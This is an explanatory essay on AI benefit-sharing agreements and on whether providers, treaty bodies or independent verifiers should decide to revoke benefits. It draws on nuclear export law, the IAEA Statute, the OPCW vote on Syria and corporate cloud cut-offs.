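# Who Should Decide to Revoke AI Benefits: Providers, Treaty Bodies or Independent Verifiers

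## What revoking an AI benefit involves

Under an AI benefit-sharing agreement, a state or firm that leads in artificial intelligence supplies another state with something of value, such as specialised chips, computing power rented over the internet, access to an advanced model, or a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In a conditional agreement, the recipient accepts limits on its own AI development in return, and loses the benefit if it breaks them. Stopping the benefit for this reason is called revocation.

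Revoking an AI benefit requires someone to decide that a breach has happened and order the benefit stopped. That could be the provider, a treaty body in which member states vote under fixed rules, or an independent verifier, a technical body that takes instructions from neither side. No agreement of this kind is known to be in force, and the American company Anthropic was not acting under one when it suspended two models in June 2026.

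### Why a state would offer the bargain

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the motives for sharing AI benefits into three groups in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI): economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the states that host the leading developers. Offering benefits in return for restraint belongs to the third group. All states may gain if everyone follows common safety standards, yet each has some reason to ignore them, and a state with a small AI industry may fear that joining will keep it small. Making access to benefits conditional on taking part gives states a stronger reason to join. The report cites as a precedent Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying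 to contain its dangers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, also lists sharing AI resources among the ways to attract states that are not at the frontier.

Sharing AI benefits could also discourage racing, since a state that trails the leader may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking a share of the leader's gains than by risking a winner-takes-all contest. Dennis and colleagues report an objection from formal models of AI competition, in which sharing technology narrows the leader's advantage and can tempt the trailing state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

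The racing argument also depends on the laggard believing that the leader will keep providing the benefit. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper on AI agents built to refuse orders that would breach a treaty, argues that the leading state could go back on its promise more easily as the gap in capability widens. A recipient that had planned around the benefit could then end up more dependent on outsiders than if it had never signed. The paper suggests that treaty-following agents could make promises of future benefits nearly irrevocable. But if nobody can withdraw a benefit, withdrawal cannot serve as a penalty for cheating. If the treaty makes the benefit conditional, somebody must still establish for the agents that the condition has not been met.

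### How each kind of benefit stops

Dennis and colleagues divide what a state can share into the resources for building AI (computing power, skilled people, data, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and money from AI profits or taxes. How much of each can be revoked depends largely on how much the recipient already has.

The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, so the recipient has no copy to keep using after access ends. The recipient's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface, or API. To end the service, the provider disables the accounts or refuses requests from the country concerned, which can take minutes. Companies already restrict access by country. In January 2025, neither ChatGPT nor Claude was available in China, Iran, Russia or Venezuela. Individuals can often get round such a block with a virtual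 private network, which disguises where a connection comes from, but a ministry that runs its tax system on the model would find it harder to avoid detection.

Rented computing power is nearly as easy to stop. Dennis and colleagues say one attraction of cloud computing is that the supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review relies on this ability. Firms would need a licence to train models above a computing threshold, and computing providers could refuse service to firms without one.

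With chips, a government can refuse the next export licence and a manufacturer can cancel the next shipment, but those already in the recipient's data centres keep running. The recipient loses only replacements and upgrades, so the penalty takes effect slowly, and a state that expects to be caught can stockpile first. Controls built into the chips might one day change this. Dennis and colleagues caution that such controls still need substantial research, and Scholefield and colleagues add that hardware already in circulation might need retrofitting or phasing out.

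Once the recipient holds a copy of the weights, the provider cannot cut off access and can do little more than withhold the next version. If the developer has released the weights publicly, anyone can pass a copy to the recipient, whatever the treaty requires. The provider also cannot take back training it has given, data it has shared or money it has paid.

Revocation is the strongest penalty when the recipient never really possesses the benefit, but such benefits are also the most likely to create the dependence that recipients fear. The penalty can be weak if the recipient can get the same thing elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most of the world could use freely downloadable models near the frontier. They use this to question whether sharing is needed, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that withdrawal would hurt.

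### Five steps, and who can hold them

Revoking an AI benefit takes at least five steps, so "Who should decide?" is more than one question. Suppose a treaty bars the recipient from training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, one of several thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collect. Reports then emerge of a very large training run.

| Step | The question in this example | Who could hold it |
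|---|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | How many operations did the run use? | Verifier, or the provider from its own cloud records |
| Finding non-compliance | Did the run exceed the limit as the treaty defines it? | Verifier, treaty body, court or provider |
| Choosing the consequence | A warning, a partial stop or a full one? | Treaty body or provider |
| Carrying it out | Who closes the accounts or halts the shipments? | Provider |
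| Restoring the benefit | Is the recipient back within its limits, and does supply resume? | Verifier on the facts; treaty body or provider on the order |

Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a computing threshold should cover only a model's initial training or also the computing used to improve and run it afterwards. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every figure in the logs and still disagree about whether the recipient had broken its commitment. More measurement would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the treaty means.

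Existing proposals already assign different steps to different bodies. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, government AI safety institutes judge whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, and the member states then ensure that its development pauses. In another scheme they describe, an international organisation certifies that states meet common standards, and the certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Only the fourth step, carrying out the cut-off, is hard to reassign, because the servers and chip factories belong to the provider or to companies under its government's laws. An outside body that orders a cut-off therefore needs the provider to act on the order.

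### Reasons for a cut-off, and two ways to get it wrong

A recipient's breach is one reason to stop a benefit. A provider may also use revocation as leverage for something unrelated, such as a vote at the United Nations, a trade concession or a military base. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state could come to rely on foreign models for growth and public services, and that the provider could then threaten to revoke access unless the state adopts certain policies. A provider may also have a concern unrelated to the recipient's conduct, such as a dangerous flaw in the model or a change in the provider's domestic law.

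When a service stops, the recipient can't tell from that alone whether the provider is responding to a breach, addressing a safety problem or seeking leverage. A provider that wants leverage also has a strong incentive to cite a breach or a safety problem. Motives can mix without dishonesty too, since restrictions meant to prevent misuse can consolidate power among a few actors whether or not anyone intends it. This is the main reason to separate the finding of non-compliance from the decision about how to respond. Publishing the finding with evidence at least requires the provider to name the commitment that the recipient broke.

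Even a decision-maker with no ulterior motive can err, either by cutting off a recipient that has kept its commitments or by letting the benefit continue for one that has broken them. In the second case, the provider may be supplying the chips that the recipient is using to cheat. When the evidence is imperfect, a stricter standard of proof reduces wrongful cut-offs but increases missed breaches.

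The choice of judge matters even when everyone is honest, because parties who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether to revoke. Let p be the probability that a breach has occurred, W the harm from a wrongful cut-off and M the harm from a missed breach. Cutting off access does less expected harm when p is greater than W / (W + M). In an invented example, a recipient whose hospitals depend on the model might put W at nine times M, and would want 90 per cent certainty of a breach before anyone cut off access. A provider that fears a secret weapons programme might put M at nine times W and act at 10 per cent.

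### The default when a treaty names no judge

If the agreement is silent on who decides, general international law fills the gap, and it mostly leaves the decision with the states themselves.

Treaty law provides one way to revoke a benefit. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal ground or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. A secret training run above the agreed limit would very likely qualify. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others may suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, according to the text reproduced by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states. A single party friendly to the recipient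 can therefore block a collective response, though a party specially affected by the breach may still suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulter. Article 65 also requires notice, normally of at least three months except in cases of special urgency, so this route is usually much slower than a switch that works in minutes.

The other route is a countermeasure, an act that would normally break an obligation but that the law excuses because it responds to another state's wrongful act. The treaty stays in force while the injured state temporarily withholds what it owes. Articles 49 to 54 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* set out the rules. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body of legal experts that drafted them, explained in its commentary that a state which acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk.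 If no breach occurred, the state that cut off the benefit becomes the wrongdoer, even if it honestly believed that one had.

Several conditions apply even when the breach is real:

- The aim must be to bring the other state back into compliance, and punishment is not a permitted purpose. As far as possible the state must choose a measure that it can reverse. Pausing access to a hosted model fits this well.
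- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- It must suspend the countermeasure if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal with power to bind both sides, unless the other state fails to cooperate with that procedure in good faith. Once the other state has fully complied, including by making good the harm, the countermeasure must end.
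- The response must be in proportion to the injury.

It is hard to predict whether a tribunal will find a penalty proportionate. When France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London, the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal found that this was not clearly disproportionate. In a later case, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary unjustifiably abandoned their joint dam project. The International Court of Justice held the diversion unlawful because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. A provider could likewise identify a real breach but respond disproportionately, for instance by shutting down an entire country's access over a late report.

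These rules give recipients limited protection. They matter only where the provider *owes* the benefit. The International Law Commission classes the withdrawal of voluntary aid as retorsion, which is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, and a state may do this without proving any wrongdoing. A recipient promised access "at the provider's discretion" therefore has almost nothing to enforce. The law also does not require a countermeasure to concern the same subject as the original breach. A provider could in principle suspend AI access because the recipient had violated a fishing treaty, although a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate. Recipients most fear losing access over unrelated disputes, and the law permits some of this if the other dispute involves a genuine breach.

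It is also unclear who may act. A secret training run might endanger everyone without injuring any particular state, and Article 54 leaves open whether states other than the injured one may take countermeasures. That wording was a compromise that followed strong opposition from a few influential governments. A private company is not a party to the treaty, so if it closes the accounts on its own initiative, the dispute falls mainly under contract and domestic law.

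The largest weakness is that a provider acts "at its own risk" only if someone can impose the consequences. The Commission acknowledged that its articles could not create compulsory dispute settlement. Without a court that has jurisdiction, a provider that cuts off an innocent recipient may never have to answer for it. States can write something better into the treaty, since under Article 55 the Commission's articles give way to special rules. Members of the World Trade Organization have done so. A member needs authorisation from the organisation's Dispute Settlement Body before it suspends trade concessions because another member has ignored a ruling.

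## The case for letting the provider decide

Supporters of provider discretion want whoever controls the supply to judge compliance as well. A provider that had to ask permission before revoking benefits, as a WTO member must before it retaliates, would lose much of its leverage over the recipient. Writers on American export policy come closest to making the full argument, because many of them want the US government to keep control over the chips and models that American companies sell abroad.

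Part of the case is speed, since a government that consults nobody can decide within hours. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company disabled both the same day, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. A council might take weeks to meet and vote, and by then the recipient could have finished the training run the treaty forbade.

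The provider may also have evidence of a breach that it cannot share, such as an intercepted message or a report from an informant inside a data centre. To convince a council, it would have to show the evidence to governments friendly to the recipient, and it might lose the source. A provider that decides for itself can act without revealing its evidence. The drawback is that an innocent recipient cannot rebut evidence it never sees.

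Supporters add that the provider suffers much of the harm if it trusts the wrong state, while a treaty body's council member on another continent might lose nothing. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, warn that a Gulf company with sole control of exported chips could use them maliciously or pass the technology to American adversaries. The provider's exposure is a good reason to give it a large say in the decision, but the recipient suffers most of the harm from a wrongful cut-off, which weakens the case for letting the provider decide alone.

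A stronger argument is that a provider's threat to revoke benefits is more credible. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace regard the threat to refuse future export licences as Washington's best tool for securing compliance, because AI chips last only three to five years. They think the United States should make a deal only if it will have the information and leverage to reduce or end the recipient's access. Washington can refuse licences without anyone's consent. If the decision were collective, a recipient that could count on a friend to block it would have less to fear.

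Letting the provider decide may also be the only deal available. The Trump administration opposes working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), although it is still talking to allies about responses to certain security threats. A government with that view is unlikely to sign a treaty that lets an outside body decide when American exports stop.

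### Who would judge in "Chips for Peace"

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an international agreement built around control of supply. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most other states could join if they made the same three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The members that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits, perhaps as subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. Members would also coordinate export controls and other measures to stop outsiders from building dangerous systems and undercutting the agreement.

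The benefits would compensate states for the burden of regulation. A state that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe's proposal can rely on control of supply because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. He warns against benefits that a state could keep after defecting, such as chips and model weights.

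An intergovernmental organisation would issue safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe lists several ways to catch a member that doesn't comply. The organisation's experts could inspect it, and other members could evaluate it, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The most influential members would also use their own intelligence services, law enforcement and diplomacy.

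O'Keefe does not say who would weigh these findings and order an expulsion, or by what vote. His proposal has no rule for cases where inspectors clear a state but American intelligence contradicts them. The governments that license chip exports would probably decide, since they could stop the chips without waiting for a formal expulsion. O'Keefe partly anticipates this problem, suggesting that members may eventually want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful among them. He also thinks an international body trusted to regulate national AI industries directly is out of reach for now.

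Powerful members could also be too lenient. O'Keefe notes that governments may treat their national champions leniently to serve security goals. A provider has a similar reason to overlook a breach by a recipient it values as an ally.

### The chip-export rule of 2025

The United States already exercises wide discretion over supply. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule on exports of advanced AI chips to every country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, explain that it sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred. A large middle group of all other countries could buy chips up to a cap.

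The cap for a middle-group country was equivalent to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, and the country could double it by signing an agreement with Washington. A company could import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. Data-centre operators that met strict security and reporting standards could exceed the caps but could not build the very largest sites. The rule also restricted where companies could store the weights of the most powerful models. The US government had set limits on AI computing for most of the world without giving any foreign state a vote. India and Israel complained that they were not in the favoured group.

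The rule was due to take effect on 15 May, but by 16 May the Trump administration had rescinded it and was making separate deals with Gulf states. The rule would have let a foreign company that met the security standards buy the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. The administration was reportedly considering a deal that would give one Emirati company, G42, more than a million. A potential recipient's prospects had changed greatly in four months, although no one had found that it had kept or broken a commitment.

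Supporters of provider discretion can count this flexibility as an advantage, since a treaty council might still be debating the old caps, but a recipient planning a data centre around chips that last three to five years will see it differently. Discretion also does not guarantee a quick decision. The Biden administration took months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and G42. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy feared that dozens of separate negotiations would overwhelm the State and Commerce departments, and that the government would end up stopping exports "by accident rather than design".

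Even a recipient with an export licence has little security, because under existing American rules the government can revoke it "in whole or in part, without notice" (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*).

### How section 129 limits the president's choice

A provider can bind itself by statute to revoke benefits in specified cases. In 1978, Congress added Section 129 to the US Atomic Energy Act, listing acts that end American nuclear exports to any country that commits them.

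Some of the triggers apply only to states without recognised nuclear-weapon status. As the U.S. Code sets them out, such a state loses supply if it has:

- detonated a nuclear explosive device;
- terminated or abrogated safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use;
- materially violated a safeguards agreement;
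- carried out work directly significant for making nuclear explosives, without sufficient progress towards stopping.

Other triggers, which apply to any country, include materially violating a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and helping another state work towards a nuclear bomb.

The president decides whether any of this has happened, even for a breach of an IAEA agreement, where international inspectors may have reached their own view. The section sets no deadline for a finding and gives the accused state no hearing. Once the president makes the finding, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot license the exports, according to eCFR's *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports*.

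The president can still waive the cut-off by determining that it would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardise the common defence and security. He must send Congress his reasons and wait 60 days of continuous session, during which Congress can block the waiver by enacting a joint resolution. Until 2008 Congress could block a waiver with a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that the Supreme Court had ruled against such vetoes in 1983. Since the president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to stop a president who insisted on supplying a violator. If Congress does not block the waiver, exports can resume under licence, provided they meet the other legal requirements.

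India shows how far a waiver can go. The United States halted nuclear exports to India some years after India's 1974 nuclear test, and India tested again in 1998. In 2006 Congress passed a special law, now in the U.S. Code, that let the president waive section 129 for anything India had done before 18 July 2005. He could also waive the trigger for weapons-related work, whenever that work took place, which mattered because India was keeping its arsenal. Before using either power, he had to determine that India had met several conditions, including a credible plan to separate its civil and military facilities. President George W. Bush made that determination in 2008. The waiver lapses if a president determines that India has tested a device since 18 December 2006.

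An AI version of section 129 could treat a training run above the agreed limit, or the transfer of model weights to a barred state, as a breach. Such a law would make the provider's threat more credible, because a president who found a breach would have to stop the exports or defend a waiver to Congress. He could still avoid that choice by not making a finding.

Section 129 gives almost no protection to a recipient that keeps its commitments. It specifies when the United States must stop exports but never requires it to continue them. Congress widened the grounds for stopping exports in 2005, and the section now also bars nuclear exports to any government that the secretary of state identifies as a sponsor of terrorism, even one that has broken no nuclear commitment, unless the president grants a waiver.

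Chavez proposes limits to protect the recipient. Washington could cut off a trusted partner only for specified reasons, such as diverting technology to a banned user, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster process for emergencies, and would keep AI systems running for essential services such as health care. It would also have to name the legal authority it was using, so that it could not present the cut-off as the company's own decision. Chavez wants Congress eventually to put these limits into law, because a new administration can quickly undo an executive promise. Washington would still decide whether one of the permitted reasons applied.

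### When the provider is a firm

A company can stop a service under the terms its customer accepted, without a treaty or a government finding. Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without any order from the US government.

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how a provider makes such a decision. In May 2025 the company announced that an internal review, with help from an outside firm, had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service (Microsoft 2025). On 6 August *The Guardian* reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this. On 15 August the company announced a new review by the law firm Covington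 & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled specified subscriptions used by a unit in the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The review was still under way.

Microsoft and the advisers it had hired established the facts by examining the company's financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised to keep those private. Smith said they had found evidence for "elements of" the newspaper's report, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He acknowledged that *The Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft could not obtain. The Associated Press went further in its account in SecurityWeek, reporting that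 Microsoft's review had found its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians.

Microsoft discussed the decision with the ministry, but Smith mentioned no appeal to anyone outside the company. He also wrote that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. The cut-off came 50 days after the newspaper's report and more than four months after Microsoft cleared the same customer. A company may take months to learn that it has a reason to disable an account, even if it can then do so quickly.

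A treaty limit would be harder for a company to police. Microsoft acknowledged in May that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Suppose a recipient subject to the 10^24 limit split a training run between two cloud companies and its own data centre. Each cloud company might see only computing use well within the limit. A company that noticed one very large job would know how much computing it had sold, but it might have to look at the customer's data to tell whether the customer was training a model or simulating the weather.

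O'Keefe expects that monitoring the largest cloud customers would reveal most of the likely frontier developers, but he gives that task to governments, which could combine records from several companies. A single company can supply good evidence about its own customers but may not be able to tell whether a state has kept a treaty.

The company would also apply its own rules. The Israeli unit lost its services under terms that Microsoft wrote and could change. A state might lose access for conduct that the treaty allows, or keep access after a treaty breach that the company's terms do not cover.

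### Would a provider that abused its power lose its customers?

The main objection to provider discretion is that the provider will use it for other ends. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest, for example, that Washington could ask Gulf states for support at the United Nations, better military access or lower tariffs in return for chips, though they acknowledge that linking so many issues has costs. A state can refuse such terms before it signs, but refusing is much harder once it depends on the supply.

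Abuse would also weaken the deterrent that supporters value. Let a be the chance that a breach leads to a cut-off, and u the chance that the provider cuts the recipient off for an unrelated reason, whether or not the recipient complies. If the two are independent and the recipient would lose L from a cut-off, complying reduces its expected loss by only a(1 − u)L. The recipient has reason to comply when this reduction exceeds what it would gain by cheating.

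In an invented case where L is 100, a provider that punishes 80 per cent of breaches and never cuts anyone off for other reasons creates an incentive worth 80. A slow council that punishes 40 per cent creates one worth 40. But if the provider is more likely than not to cut off the recipient over an unrelated dispute, the incentive it creates falls below the council's, because a state that expects to lose the benefit anyway has little reason to comply.

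Defenders reply that reputation will keep u low, because a provider that arbitrarily cuts off one customer frightens the rest into buying elsewhere. Chavez, who wants legal limits on cut-offs, accepts part of this argument. The Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as the country meets agreed security terms, and officials have called the promise "ironclad". Chavez thinks that breaking such a public promise without a compelling reason would harm Washington, even though no law enforces it. He also expects each visible cut-off to give partners another reason to replace American technology, and expects some to choose Chinese systems. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* similarly argues that the June 2026 directive strengthened a movement in Europe and beyond to rely less on American technology.

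In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, set out Washington's advice that its partners stop trying to become self-sufficient. He argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that countries which build their own chips, clouds and models will spend fortunes copying last year's technology while American firms move ahead. He would have them seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute something new within a group of trusted partners. His example is Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The coalition was about to expand to 24 countries, according to Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*.

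Consensus Drift criticizes Helberg and the White House's technology office, which encourages countries to build on American systems, for not discussing what partners should do if Washington withdraws access. Helberg recalls that the United States had no national champion in 5G network equipment, bought from trusted allies and prospered by building software on top. The omission matters because a country keeps the radio masts it has bought if relations sour, but can lose access to a hosted model the same day.

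If Helberg is right that a customer who builds at home will fall a generation behind, that customer is likely to stay even after a cut-off it considers unjust, and reputation is a weaker restraint than its defenders suppose. Early evidence from Europe suggests that leaving is slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America’s digital empire has a trust problem* calls the technological task of reducing dependence on American infrastructure "herculean". Uren (2026), in *Europe Wants to Wean Itself Off U.S. Tech*, welcomed the European Commission's plans but expected little effect in the short term. Chavez adds that even a European-owned service may run on American chips and software. After the June directive, allied leaders reportedly discussed a special channel to restore their access.

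The reputation argument therefore assumes that the recipient has another supplier of comparable quality and can switch before the damage is done. But having that other supplier would also soften the penalty for a real breach. Nuclear trade with India is an example. India signed nuclear cooperation agreements with France and Russia in 2008, within months of an international decision to exempt it from some export restrictions. The American law approving Washington's own agreement that year made it US policy to try to prevent India from buying elsewhere if American supply ever stopped. Chips for Peace would go further and have the main suppliers exclude a violator together. That would make the penalty for cheating much heavier, but it would also remove the competitors that a wrongly accused state could turn to.

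The reply also depends on whoever orders the cut-off caring about lost sales. A company that acts on its own bears the loss itself, but if a government gives the order, officials may accept the company's loss of customers for the sake of a foreign-policy goal.

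## The case for decision by a treaty body

If one government's officials can stop a benefit for reasons of their own, the recipient has to trust that government through every future election and quarrel. Supporters of a treaty body want a council of member states to decide instead, by voting on the inspectors' findings.

Supporters' strongest argument is that more states would sign an agreement if a treaty body made the decision. A state that limits its own AI development gives up years of progress it may never recover. It has little reason to do so if its supplier, which may also be its rival, will judge whether it has cheated. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, made a related point at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he warned that countries do not trust one another on advanced technology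 and said any arrangement must give all of them a meaningful role, including those without the best models or strongest armies.

No state has yet accepted a cap on its own models from its supplier. Some states do accept a supplier as judge, such as the United Arab Emirates, which is taking American chips on terms that leave the judgement to Washington. But those terms mostly concern keeping the chips secure, and a treaty that capped the Emirates' own models would be much more demanding.

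A collective finding can also get other suppliers to join the cut-off. If Washington alone declares a breach, a supplier elsewhere can disbelieve the claim and sell to the recipient. That is harder when the supplier's own government has seen the evidence and voted. In the invented case above, the provider's threat created an incentive worth 80 and the slow council's threat one worth 40. Suppose the recipient could replace a share s of its loss by buying elsewhere after the provider acted, but could replace nothing after a council decision that bound every supplier. The incentive created by the provider's threat would fall to 80(1 − s), so the council would deter better if s were more than one half.

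Supporters add that a council has to give reasons, which makes abuse easier to see. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) distinguishes governance from discretion in American reviews of new models. A governance process has published thresholds, time limits and someone accountable for the result, while discretion rests on relationships and often on politics. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts Anthropic's complaint that the June 2026 order "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. A council that revoked a benefit would at least have to name the limit the recipient had broken.

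A treaty body can publish its reasons without exposing every source. De Mooy points out that the United States has long published the technical thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A treaty body could likewise publish the inspectors' estimate of a training run without revealing who tipped them off. This works only if the inspectors can confirm the tip independently. If the only evidence is an intercepted message, the council must either take one member's word for it or drop the matter.

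### How the IAEA can withdraw nuclear assistance

The closest working model is the Statute of the IAEA, which dates from 1956. It was written for a bargain much like the one proposed for AI, in which states receive nuclear assistance and promise not to use it for military purposes. Article XII.C sets out what happens when a recipient breaks that promise:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff.
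2. The Director General must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a council of member states.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If it has, the Board calls on the state to put it right at once.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members of the Agency and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
5. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may order a cut or suspension of assistance, ask for materials and equipment back, or do both.

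Article XIX also allows suspension from the rights of membership for persistent violations. The Board recommends suspension, and the General Conference, in which every member has one vote, decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

None of these steps needs a vote in the Security Council. The Council learns of the breach at the fourth step and may impose its own penalties, subject to its members' vetoes, but the Board can stop assistance without waiting for it. The Board also need not move slowly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides the process of reporting a state to the Security Council into steps, separates the Board's formal finding from the inspectors' report, and notes that the last three steps can happen together.

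The fifth step covers assistance provided by the Agency "or by a member", so on paper a majority of the Board can order a member to stop supplying. The fourth step reaches further, because reports to the Agency's members and the General Assembly alert every country that it may need to react, as Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat observe in *IAEA safeguards sanctions*. But an alert is weaker than an order, and a supplier outside the Agency's arrangements could ignore it. To bring every supplier into a cut-off, an AI treaty would have to oblige them to join.

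The Statute also gives the recipient some protections that a recipient under American export law lacks. The Board's own penalties are limited to nuclear assistance and membership rights, so it cannot respond to a breach with tariffs or a travel ban. The Agency may not make its help subject to political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. A state that disputes the meaning of the Statute can go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails, unless the parties agree on another method.

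The Statute still has large gaps. It does not define a "reasonable time", and it allows the Board to stop assistance but never requires it to, even after the Board finds a breach. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to June 2022. The low number could mean that most states comply, that inspectors miss breaches, or that governments on the Board dislike accusing one another.

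### The vote to suspend Syria

The chemical weapons treaty is a harder test, because the accused state had powerful allies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, reported in 2020 that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017. In July 2020 its Executive Council asked Syria to declare the weapons and correct its earlier declarations within 90 days, but Syria missed the deadline. On 21 April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, suspended some of Syria's rights on a motion France had introduced on behalf of 46 countries. The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

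The rules ask members to seek consensus and, failing that, to decide by a two-thirds majority, according to Syria Direct. SpaceWar reported that 87 countries voted for the motion, 15, including Russia, China and Iran, voted against it, and 34 abstained. Since 87 is less than two-thirds of the 136 countries that took part, the motion passed only because abstentions did not count as votes. Syria complained that just 45 per cent of the treaty's 193 members had supported the decision, according to Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?*. The percentage is right, but requiring a majority of all members would let states protect an ally by not attending.

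Either Russia or China could have vetoed a similar motion in the Security Council. At the OPCW, opponents needed 44 votes to block the 87 in favour, and they fell 29 short. The vote is the best evidence that a treaty body can act against a state backed by a great power.

It is less reassuring about how governments vote. The Washington think tank FDD (2021) described several of the countries that voted no as habitual opponents of strong action. Mexico and Cameroon had supported the Council's decision in July 2020 but abstained on the suspension itself. India and the United Arab Emirates abstained both times, and 57 members did not vote at all. Some of these governments may have doubted the evidence, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. The vote also followed attacks with poison gas, which nearly every state condemns in public. A training run slightly above an agreed limit would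 probably cause far less outrage, and a recipient with many trading partners might get the 44 votes against suspension that Syria could not.

Bloc voting also weakens one of the usual reasons for trusting a council's judgement. If nine members each have a 70 per cent chance of judging the evidence correctly, and they judge independently, a simple majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they instead vote as three blocs of three, the council in effect has only three judges, and its majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time. If one bloc holds five seats, the council is no more reliable than a single member.

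Defenders can reply that a provider acting alone is also a single judge, and one with an interest in the result. They can also propose limiting what the council votes on. If the treaty defines the limit as a number of computing operations and inspectors determine how many were performed, members have less room to favor their allies when deciding whether a breach occurred. A bloc of members can still refuse to impose any consequence.

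### The cost of delay

Syria lost its rights more than four years after the attack on Lataminah and nine months after the Council's request. By then, a state could have finished a forbidden training run. Part of the delay came from establishing who was responsible, and any other judge that insisted on proof would also need time for that. But the nine months came after the investigators had reported, while the members waited for Syria's deadline to pass and for their conference to meet.

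An AI treaty could shorten delays by allowing temporary decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes this power in a draft treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits on AI training immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

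The same design could work for a benefit. The head of the technical body could suspend a recipient's access to a hosted model for 30 days on strong evidence, and the council would then have to confirm the suspension or let access resume. That would remove much of the provider's advantage in speed, and a deadlocked council would not leave an innocent recipient cut off indefinitely. A suspension would do less for chips, since those already delivered keep running.

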